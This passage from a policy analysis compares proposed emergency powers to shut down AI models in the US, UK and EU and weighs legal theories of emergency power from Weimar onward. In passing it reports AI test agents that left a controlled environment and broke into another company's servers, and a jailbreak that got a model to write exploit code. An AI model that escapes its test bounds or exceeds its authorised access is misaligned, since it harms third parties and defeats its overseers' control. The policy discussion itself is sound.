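The jailbreak that prompted the June order would probably not have qualified under the bill. Amazon's researchers were using adversarial means to look for weaknesses in Fable 5, which is close to the bill's definition of red-teaming. If they worked in a controlled environment, the testing exclusion would rule the jailbreak out. If they didn't, the exclusion wouldn't apply, but nobody had died or lost $100 million, and Fable had hidden nothing from a monitor. Anthropic did refuse to withdraw the model, but officials had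 demanded this informally, before any legal order existed, so it is hard to call the demand a lawful instruction.

The government's best argument would be loss of control. Anthropic did not intend Fable to write code that exploits software flaws, so by writing it, Fable could be said to pursue an unintended goal. But Fable was doing what its users asked. All the bill's examples involve a system that disobeys or interferes with its own restrictions or monitoring, whereas the researchers got around Fable's restrictions from outside.

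The answer hardly changes if a group linked to China had already used the technique, as officials reportedly suspected. That would be misuse by people rather than testing, and the bill seems to cover such misuse only after it causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This limit would have spared Anthropic's customers a pointless shutdown if the jailbreak was as minor as the security expert Katie Moussouris thought. But if the jailbreak had really made advanced hacking available to the public, the department would have had to wait for that harm before ordering a shutdown. Officials would then presumably use export controls again, which the bill does not change.

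The Hugging Face case is closer, even though the breach began inside a test. Red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and agents that had broken into another company's servers had plainly left that environment. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying then. OpenAI could reply that the whole run was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill doesn't define.

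### Proposals with different defaults

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, proposes that Congress create an independent AI security agency with a narrow emergency power. Faced with a credible and acute threat, the agency would carry out a 72-hour review and then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would validate the finding, and the agency would have to put its determination in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, whereas under H.R. 9917 the order stands when the Secretary fails to answer a petition.

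The remedy would depend on the finding. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring. If the model gave attackers moderate help, the remedy might be narrower access and better logging. If it had a high-risk capability and users could bypass its safeguards, the agency could impose temporary restrictions. An acute national security threat would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

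Rasser argues that the agency could assess a frontier model in three days, even though developers spend months testing their own, because it would only be checking one specific claim, using measurements it had already taken in a 30-day review before release. That is plausible for a jailbreak that somebody can write down and repeat, but it also assumes a capable agency. He would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that has done more than 40 evaluations but, by his estimate, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. To protect the agency from political and industry pressure, he proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and unclassified findings. He doesn't explain what would stop the agency from issuing a new order the day after the old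 one lapsed.

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, is more concerned with the company's right to be heard. She proposes that the government disclose a jailbreak to the developer in confidence and allow a defined period to fix it, as security researchers already do with ordinary software flaws. Officials would escalate only if the fix failed. The developer would get written notice, a chance to respond and a route of appeal. She doesn't say how long the period should be, and she makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm, which a government that wanted to act quickly would probably claim.

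Maldonado also proposes that before an American closed model is restricted, someone should show that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same capability. This would have forced officials to answer Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws, but it seems too strong as a general rule. A closed model might make an attack much cheaper or easier even if a clumsier open one could manage it, and as open models improve, the government would find it harder to act at all. The administration could adopt some of her protections as its own protocols without Congress, but it could then drop them just as easily.

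OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), gives the government the least power. Published ten days before the June order, it would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. That is hard to reconcile with leaving every release decision to the developer, even against CAISI's advice. The proposal contains no emergency power, so it would not have covered a flaw found three days after launch. It would also override state laws on the same risks, which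 could rule out a shutdown power like California's.

### The June facts under H.R. 9917 and under Rasser's scheme

The table is based on the assumption, which favors the government, that the jailbreak counted as a covered incident under H.R. 9917. For Rasser's scheme, the assumption is that the review began on 12 June.

| | What happened | H.R. 9917 | Rasser's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction begins | 12 June | 12 June | About 15 June, after the review |
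| Measure | Ban on all foreign users, so the models went offline everywhere | Anything proportionate, perhaps a block on one pattern of use | A patch and monitoring, or temporary limits on access |
| Company's challenge | Private talks | Petition by 14 June, answer or automatic refusal by 19 June, court petition by 11 August | Court review, with no dates specified |
| Written reasons | None published | Report to Congress, no deadline | Determination by mid-July |
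| End of the order | 30 June, after a bargain | When the Secretary chooses, unless a court intervenes | Mid-July at the latest, unless a validated finding supports it |

Rasser's deadlines alone would not have brought the models back sooner, because a temporary order could have lasted until mid-July, about two weeks longer than the real one. The benefit would have come from the three-day review, when the agency could have run Amazon's prompts on other public models. Three days is probably long enough to find out whether those models could do the same, as Anthropic claimed. If they could, Rasser's scheme would favor patching the model while it stayed online. Even under a full suspension, Anthropic would have known the date by which the government had to justify it.

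Waiting for the review would leave people exposed to the risk for three days. In the Hugging Face case, even a review that started the moment the agents reached the internet would have finished about when the break-in began. A short provisional order during the review would solve this, but it would sometimes shut down a harmless model for three days.

H.R. 9917 would have allowed the government to act as fast as it did with the real order. Its one improvement is that banning every foreigner in the world in response to one prompting technique would be hard to defend as proportionate, because the bill explicitly allows the Secretary to target a single pattern of use. Anthropic's new classifier was roughly that kind of targeted measure. But the company would have had to win that argument before the Secretary or a court while its models were offline.

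### The case for and against the bill

Lieu bases his case largely on the events of June. He argues that the government already had the power to take a model offline, but had to improvise with a trade law that offered no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He compares the bill to federal agencies' powers to recall contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. He also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to maintain a shutdown capability. As Lieu reports it, the poll question was about the capability, and a voter could support that requirement without wanting the Homeland Security Secretary to decide when to shut a model down.

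Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to both halves of the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says it is very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely that officials would misuse it. He also warns that developers would do no more than the federal standard requires and stop competing on safety, and that American companies would fall behind foreign rivals not subject to American law. He adds that a kill switch for a communications technology raises First Amendment concerns. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010, and its backers gave up partly because of fears about speech.

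The bill's wording supports the worry about misuse, since a hostile Secretary could find an unintended goal in the records of almost any large developer. The Hugging Face case supports the point about speed, because OpenAI itself took a week to notice anything. That point is weaker for slower dangers, such as a model that officials find concealing its abilities over several weeks. The competitiveness argument applies mainly to the cost of compliance, which is probably small for a company earning $500 million a year from one technology. The prospect of sudden shutdowns may do more to put off foreign customers, but after June they face that prospect with or without the bill.

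The dates don't support the concern, also reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The copy Lieu posted has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. That timing may also explain why the bill's testing exclusion fits the incident so badly.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has a different objection. He thinks policymakers should require monitoring instead, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face incident, which supports his case for monitoring.

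### Prospects in Congress

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, before unfinished bills expire on 3 January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. But Republicans control the House floor until January, and Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race with China and would prefer the companies to take the lead.

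The Senate has been no quicker. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had several AI bills before it in mid-September and no timetable for voting on any of them. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require developers to install a way for humans to shut a system down. Giella reports that the Senate blocked his bill in September.

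Lieu's chances improve in January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), says bipartisan interest creates openings for a law but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

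President Trump's position has shifted. In April, a Fox Business interviewer asked him whether AI should have a kill switch, and he said it should but didn't explain who would control it (Arora, 2026, *Donald Trump flags AI risks, says a 'kill switch' should exist*). By September he was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, though he added that the government should act prudently (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (WYSO, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Before the midterms he had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.

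He does not mention H.R. 9917 in any of these remarks. He might accept it, since it would give his Homeland Security Secretary a new power and take none away. He would be less likely to sign a version with expiry dates, published findings and a vote in Congress, because he has said he already has the power he needs.

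## What limits do the British and European designs contain?

The main British proposal, like H.R. 9917, would let a single official order a shutdown, but the British minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The European Union can already take AI models off its market, normally after giving the company a hearing. Neither design sets an end date for an order.

### Sobel's amendment

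The British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services. Labour MP Alex Sobel worked on it with a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel arguing in the Commons on 2 June that data centres are now part of Britain's critical infrastructure but that the state has no means to "pull the plug" if an AI attack or takeover hits them.

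The text appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would not create a shutdown power directly. It would let ministers create "last-resort powers" later through regulations, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. Under those regulations the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it runs, on reasonable grounds to believe three things:

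- there is a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system;
- the use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A minister could therefore act before anybody had died, which H.R. 9917 would often not allow. But something must already have gone wrong in a computer system, so a worrying test result would not be enough. The AI system need not have acted on its own. If a criminal gang used a chatbot to help it break into the electricity grid, the minister could shut down the chatbot because it had contributed to the compromise.

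Although the power in NC12 is called a "last resort", the minister would not have to try milder measures first. NC12 also contains no express test of proportionality, but British courts would probably apply one under human rights law if an order interfered with a company's property. Closing a data centre could disrupt hospitals or banks that rely on it, and the minister would have no stated duty to weigh that harm.

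NC12 is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said NC12 would help if the government had reason to believe that somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But NC12 only counts an AI system as "used or deployed" if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, can use it, so a model still in training would not qualify. ControlAI also hopes that NC12 would put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The definition appears only in a list of subjects that the minister must cover in a report every six months, and no power depends on it.

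### A second way to close a data centre

The regulations would have to require operators of data centres used for AI to have equipment that can carry out a shutdown, maintain a secure line to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to meet any of these duties would be a criminal offence.

The regulations could then let the minister, or anyone the minister designates, act if they reasonably believe that an operator has committed such an offence or may be about to. The permitted actions include closing the premises and turning systems off. Read literally, this would allow the government to close a data centre because its operator had skipped an emergency exercise, even with no emergency under way. Ministers could write narrower regulations, but NC12 would not require them to.

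The special right to go to court applies to this second power. When the government uses it, the minister must give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and explain the right to apply to the High Court. The court can confirm, change or cancel the requirements, and can order compensation. Compensation is a useful safeguard because a mistaken closure then costs the government money as well as the company.

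None of this applies to the main shutdown order. The notice in NC12 describes action the government has already taken, and it concerns enforcement against a suspected offence. Computer Weekly reported instead that the government would have to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. A company facing the main order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted within the law. The High Court can suspend a minister's decision during such a case, but NC12 sets no timetable and gives the company no right to compensation if the main order turns out to be unlawful.

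Within seven days of a main shutdown order, the minister must lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. That is much better than the unexplained June order in Washington, but MPs would not vote on whether the order should continue.

### Switching back on

NC12 has no expiry date. Instead, the regulations would set out a post-mortem process that a data centre must complete before it may resume. The centre would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent a recurrence.

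This differs from both a sunset clause and California's plan. Under NC12, the data centre would stay closed until it had finished the process, even if the danger had passed. That is sensible if the cause is a flaw that would produce the same emergency again. It also puts the burden of ending the order on the company, and NC12 does not specify who decides whether the company has done enough. A hostile minister could keep a data centre closed by finding each set of repairs inadequate.

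The operator may also be unable to make the repairs, because it usually rents out computing power and did not build the AI system running on its machines. If the flaw lies in an American company's model, the operator can remove the model but can't fix it.

### The version in the Lords

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version in August, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revision keeps the single minister, the seven-day report and the open-ended duration. It mainly changes who must obey and what happens if they don't.

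Clement-Jones would extend the duties to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. If the company that built a faulty model also deploys it, that company would then have to prepare for a shutdown and carry out the repairs. Breaking the duties could lead to two years in prison. He would also widen the trigger to include compromises involving an AI system "operating from data centres", even one that the public cannot use. This would cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test if it caused a compromise with catastrophic potential. However, the minister could stop such a model only by closing the data centre, because the power to shut down an individual AI system would still cover only widely deployed ones.

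The revision contains a drafting error that affects the safeguards. Clement-Jones inserted a new subsection (6) on prison terms, which moved the enforcement powers to subsection (7), but the duty to give reasons and mention the High Court still refers to subsection (6). A court would probably read the reference as the drafters intended, but anyone enacting this text should correct the error first.

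ControlAI has drafted a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Sobel and Clement-Jones are promoting new bills as well as their amendments, with the group's backing.

### The government's answer

The government did not endorse Sobel's amendment, and the Commons sent the bill to the Lords without it after a debate on 16 June. Amendments that ministers opposed had little chance that day. MPs voted 255 to 77 against one that would have required a strategy on dependence on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

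By October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was promising that the government would legislate wherever necessary and look at how companies report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his promise included no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

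The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a recurrence, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a much more alarming account of what seems to be the same clause, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a power to investigate incidents may well need to reach foreign developers. Neither includes a kill switch, so the government's response so far is to seek information about dangerous systems rather than the power to shut them down in an emergency.

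Even without NC12, Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give regulated companies directions for national security purposes. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes has warned that the government's other amendments would let ministers force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The article counts 64 government amendments and concludes that they benefit the executive more than those who scrutinise it.

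By late October the bill had reached its last main stage for amendments in the Lords. Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the new clause. The Commons, where the government has a majority, must agree to any change the Lords make.

Britain also has no general-purpose AI developer of its own to compete with the American and Chinese companies, a problem that no wording of a shutdown power would solve. Closing a British data centre might not stop a model that also runs in Virginia. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that during the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the US order against Fable 5, then four days old, as an example of a foreign decision that could derail Britain's digital plans. Some in the technology industry made a similar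 point about the Lords proposal in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, which argues that British firms should also rely less on foreign technology.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for supervising general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the Act, under which it may request three kinds of measure from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to

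- comply with its ordinary duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The second measure on this list has to meet a demanding evidence test, but the third and most drastic has no test of its own beyond "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so the Commission could not lawfully withdraw a model over a trivial breach. Still, the text gives developers little help in predicting when the Commission might withdraw one.

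A developer that refuses the "request" can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it has a strong incentive to comply. But a company that thought the request unlawful could still refuse it and argue its case, as under H.R. 9917.

In an ordinary case, the AI Office would gather evidence before asking a developer to act, and it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The June order ended with a similar bargain, but the European version follows a published procedure, and the declaration gives the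 company some assurance that the case is over, which Anthropic did not get.

Article 94 gives the developer the rights of defence set out in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission can act at once, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. In the June case, the minimum ten working days would have run from 12 to 26 June, and Fable 5 would have stayed online throughout. Under the urgent procedure, Fable 5 could have gone offline immediately, and Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing instead of having to negotiate for one.

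A developer normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding measure, and it can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The measure stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show urgency and a plausible case. The Court of Justice of the European Union can also cancel, reduce or increase a disputed fine.

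The power covers the European market, so the Commission cannot order a developer to stop using its own model internally. The Act does not apply to research and testing before release, or to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore keep using a military version of a model that the Commission had withdrawn from the market. This matters for the coup argument, though the Commission has no army and would not gain access to a model by withdrawing it.

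National authorities have a separate power over AI systems (the finished products) that present a risk. The authority first tells the company to correct the problem, usually within 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states. As under a disapproval rule, the law treats the measure as justified unless one of them objects within three months.

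### The EU's emergency mode

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, grew out of the Covid pandemic, when European governments closed borders and blocked exports of medical equipment without consulting one another. It lets the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, declare an emergency in the EU's single market, but only if the Commission proposes it. The Council decides by qualified majority, normally at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. The emergency mode lasts up to six months. The Council can extend it by up to six months at a time, and the Commission must propose each extension.

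An AI incident could in principle start this procedure. The Act covers sudden and exceptional crises, including man-made ones, that severely disrupt the movement of goods, services or people. An AI-assisted attack that stopped ports and payment systems in several countries might qualify. The emergency mode is meant to keep supplies moving, through measures such as asking companies about their stocks, asking them to prioritize essential orders, and limiting the border restrictions that governments may impose. It would not let anyone shut down the AI system responsible, but it could help Europe cope with the consequences while the Commission used the AI Act against the model.

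The emergency mode has the one safeguard that the other designs lack, a six-month limit. Officials who want to continue after that must make a new proposal and win another vote. A similar rule could apply to an AI shutdown, though six months would be far too long for a first order against a model that millions of people use.

### The designs against the checklist

| Design choice | Sobel and Clement-Jones | AI Act, Article 93 | EU emergency mode |
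|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk. Open: how likely the harm must be | "Necessary and appropriate". Open: how serious the danger must be for a withdrawal | A crisis that severely disrupts the single market. Open: whether an AI incident would count |
| Scope | Shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems. Open: whether milder measures come first | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU. Open: internal use and unreleased models | Supplies and free movement. Open: the AI system itself, which it cannot shut down |
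| Decision-maker | One minister. Open: whether to consult anyone | The Commission. Open: any role for member states in the final decision | The Council, on the Commission's proposal |
| Duration | Until the company completes repairs. Open: who judges them | No limit. Open: when the Commission must lift the measure | Six months, renewable. Open: how often |
| Legislative vote | A debate but no vote | None | None in the European Parliament |
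| Court review | High Court, with compensation for enforcement action only. Open: a timetable | A hearing first unless urgent, then the General Court. Open: a timetable | EU courts. Open: a timetable |
| Disclosure | Reasons to Parliament within seven days. Open: how to treat secret evidence | Exact grounds to the developer. Open: when the public sees them | A public decision by the Council. Open: the evidence behind it |

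### One minister or several governments?

Supporters of letting a single minister decide have mostly cited urgency. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it can damage critical infrastructure, and Sobel argued that without it the state is helpless during an attack. A minister can read secret intelligence and give an order within the hour. Another argument is that a single minister is easier to hold accountable, because MPs know whom to question and a minister who alone signed the order can't blame colleagues. NC12 weakens the accountability argument a little by using the phrase "Secretary of State", which in British law can mean any minister with that title. The department that introduced the bill has since been abolished in a reorganisation, and another has taken over the bill.

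The EU gives the emergency decision to the Council mainly because one country's measures harm the others, and governments acting alone in 2020 made shortages worse. A collective decision also protects against capture, because an ambitious leader would have to persuade at least 14 other governments, which answer to different voters and are often run by different parties. A vote in the British cabinet would offer much less protection, because the prime minister appoints its members and can dismiss them.

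These limits slow intervention. The Commission might have spent the three days before the Hugging Face break-in drafting a proposal. A minority of governments could also block action against a real danger, perhaps because the developer employed many people in their countries.

The two arrangements would work better in sequence, because speed matters most in the first few days of a shutdown and independence matters more afterwards. One minister could issue an order that lasts a week or two, and a body the minister does not control could decide whether it continues. Sobel's amendment would need only a small change to do this. It already requires the minister to report within seven days and seek a debate, and Parliament could add that the order lapses unless both Houses approve it, as emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 do.

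## Can law bind a government in an emergency at all?

A rule that a minister's order lapses unless Parliament approves it works only if the minister lets the order lapse even when he or she thinks the country is in danger. Legal theorists have argued for a century about whether governments obey such rules. If the sceptics are right, most of the seven design choices hardly matter. All sides return to the same case, Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution.

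### Article 48

Article 48 let the president take the measures necessary to restore public security and order if they were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven listed rights, including personal liberty, free speech and property. He had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, at once, and a disapproval rule required him to withdraw any measure it voted against. The drafters left the details to a later statute, which the Reichstag never passed.

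The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, first against armed uprisings and then to manage the hyperinflation of 1923. The republic survived this. *The Economic State of Emergency* (Scheuerman 2000) points out that emergency powers over the economy were also part of political life in Britain and the United States between the wars. Democracy survived in both countries too.

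The limits failed in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his budget through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg put it into force by emergency decree. The Reichstag voted the decree down, as Article 48 allowed. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag under a different article and issued a new version of the decree. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws and Hindenburg signed about sixty emergency decrees. That July he used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag building burned, he signed a decree for Adolf Hitler's new government that suspended the listed rights and stayed in force until 1945.

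### Schmitt: someone has to decide

Carl Schmitt had supplied the theory in his 1922 book *Political Theology*. Schmitt was a conservative lawyer who defended the removal of the Prussian government in court and joined the Nazi party in 1933. His book begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," and *Emergencies and the Rule of Law in a Time of COVID* (Dyzenhaus, 2020) places that sentence at the start of the debate.

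Schmitt argues that legal rules assume a normal situation, and that nobody can list in advance every emergency or what each will require. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the situation is still normal, and a constitution can at most name that person. Because the rules apply only if this person decides that they do, Schmitt concludes that the person stands above them.

The premise is hard to deny, and the AI proposals support it. The loss-of-control category in the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, is so open-ended that the Secretary of Homeland Security would largely decide what it covers. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, because the person who declares an emergency need not also decide how long it lasts or whether a particular measure was necessary. In the Roman Republic, a consul appointed the dictator, who could then serve for at most six months.

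Schmitt would reply that when the two deciders disagree, the one who wins is sovereign. Hindenburg won in the summer of 1930, which seems to fit Schmitt's view, but he won because the constitution also let him dissolve the Reichstag, with no exception for a Reichstag that had just voted against an emergency decree. If the drafters had written that exception, he would have had to break the law openly. Nobody can know whether he would have. In late 1932 he was ready to let one chancellor postpone elections past the constitutional deadline, but in January 1933 he refused the same request from the next. Two days after that chancellor resigned, Hindenburg legally appointed Hitler.

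So Article 48 is weaker evidence for Schmitt than it first appears. It shows that a disapproval rule fails when the executive can dissolve the legislature, but not that every rule would have failed.

### Posner and Vermeule: politics does the work

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of Schmitt's diagnosis but do not share his enthusiasm for dictatorship. Their 2011 book on the presidency, *The Executive Unbound*, opens by declaring that the legally constrained executive is a thing of the past, as Healy (2011) reports with some alarm in *Hail to the Tyrant*. They argue that only the executive has the information and speed to act in a crisis, and that legislators and judges know this, so legislators delegate power to the executive and judges defer to it.

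On their account, statutes meant to control the president then fail in one of two ways. According to a review in Law & Liberty, they think the 1973 law limiting the president's power to wage war has no practical force. The general law on how agencies make decisions has survived only because it is flexible enough to let the government do what it thinks necessary.

They still think presidents face limits. Vermeule (2011), in *Constitution in 2020: Caesars or Tudors*, borrows a comparison from the historian Macaulay. The Caesars kept republican forms and ruled through an army. The Tudor monarchs faced feeble legal checks but strong "natural" ones, because they had no standing army and knew the nation would revolt if pushed too far. Modern presidents face elections, opinion polls and the press. A president whom the public distrusts gets less done, and so has reason to prove good faith, for example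 by appointing members of the other party.

Weimar is at least as much a problem for this theory of political checks as it is for the lawyers. In July 1932 German voters gave the Nazis and the Communists, both enemies of the republic, more than half the seats in the Reichstag. Public opinion failed along with the law, and arguably before it. The best reply is that the United States is richer and has a much longer democratic history than Germany had in 1932. But then political checks depend on wealth and democratic history, and the theory should account for what happens when a country has little of either.

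A review by the Mises Institute raises a different problem. If the public restrains leaders by judging their sincerity, it has no defence against a leader who sincerely wants to serve it but is badly mistaken. Such errors are likely with AI. An official who honestly believes that a model is about to help someone black out a city will pass any test of sincerity, and voters can't check the technical claim.

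Political checks also constrain some interventions more than others. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was obvious to its users and drew protests from security executives. If a government quietly took control of an unreleased model, there would be no users to protest. The coup argument concerns this second kind of case, where the natural checks (soldiers and officials who can refuse) might also disappear.

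Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, tests Posner and Vermeule's book against the financial crisis of September 2008. The Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion in exchange for a 79.9% stake, without a vote in Congress. But the Treasury had no legal way to spend $700 billion on bank rescues, so its secretary had to ask Congress, and the House voted down the first bill. Posner and Vermeule can fairly point out that Congress gave way within days and granted him wide discretion. Even so, the law had established who needed whose consent. A statute that cannot stop a determined president can still set what happens if the parties don't agree, and they bargain from there. In June 2026, Anthropic's models stayed offline by law until the Commerce Secretary changed his mind, so Anthropic made most of the concessions.

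### Gross: break the law and own up

Oren Gross, a legal scholar, worries less that emergency law will fail to restrain officials than that it will spread into ordinary law. In *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), he describes two usual approaches to a crisis. One keeps the law unchanged. The other accommodates the crisis through special statutes, looser readings of existing ones, or claims that the executive has inherent powers. Every shutdown power now before a legislature takes the second approach.

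Accommodation rests on what Gross calls the assumption of separation. In *Misguided Response*, he explains that people tolerate extraordinary measures because they believe these will stay separate from the ordinary rules. He thinks this belief is usually false, because people get used to emergency measures, the next crisis seems to require stronger ones, and court rulings made in one emergency remain as precedents. German governments between 1930 and 1933 fit this pattern closely.

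Gross's alternative, for extreme cases only, is that the official should break the law and then tell the public what he did and why. The public may ratify the act, perhaps through a pardon, a law protecting him from lawsuits, or re-election, or it may punish him. He cannot know which when he acts, and Gross counts this uncertainty as an advantage because it makes acting illegally riskier. The legal rule stays unchanged for future cases.

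The model requires officials to admit openly that they broke the law, which they seldom do. Gross quotes Abraham Lincoln, who suspended the right to challenge detention in court in 1861 and asked Congress whether all the other laws should go unexecuted to avoid violating one. Yet in the same message Lincoln denied having violated any law. Officials who can cite a vague statute will nearly always do so, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did with the export regulations.

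Ratification is also a weak safeguard once the government controls what the public hears. In August 1934 Hitler merged the presidency with his own office, and about 90% of voters approved in a plebiscite. Gross's procedure has a narrower problem with AI companies. An openly unlawful order has no legal force, so a developer could ignore it, and the government would have to plead with the developer or send armed officers to a data centre. The sheer difficulty of enforcement might deter frivolous orders, but an order that can be ignored is a poor way to stop a fast-moving attack. However, Gross limits his article to violent crises such as rebellions, wars and terrorism, and many AI emergencies would not be violent.

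### Dyzenhaus: keep the emergency inside the law

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks Gross concedes too much to Schmitt, because officials who may step outside the law whenever they judge it necessary have much the same power as Schmitt's sovereign. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus argues from British, Australian and Canadian cases that law offers moral resources for responding to emergencies. For him, law is more than what statutes permit. It also requires a government to give reasons, treat people fairly and answer to somebody who can test its claims. Judges, the legislature and the executive all have to help uphold these requirements.

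He is especially critical of what he calls grey holes, where some legal procedure exists but is so weak that the government can do as it likes. He considers them worse than legal black holes, where the government acts with no legal control, because the procedure makes the government appear to be acting legally. The June order was close to a grey hole because it left Anthropic free to sue but gave no reasons that a judge could examine.

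He argues that lawmakers can design institutions for the hard cases. One of his examples is a British tribunal that hears appeals in national security deportations, where lawyers with security clearance can see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person facing deportation. A similar body could have examined Amazon's jailbreak report without publishing it.

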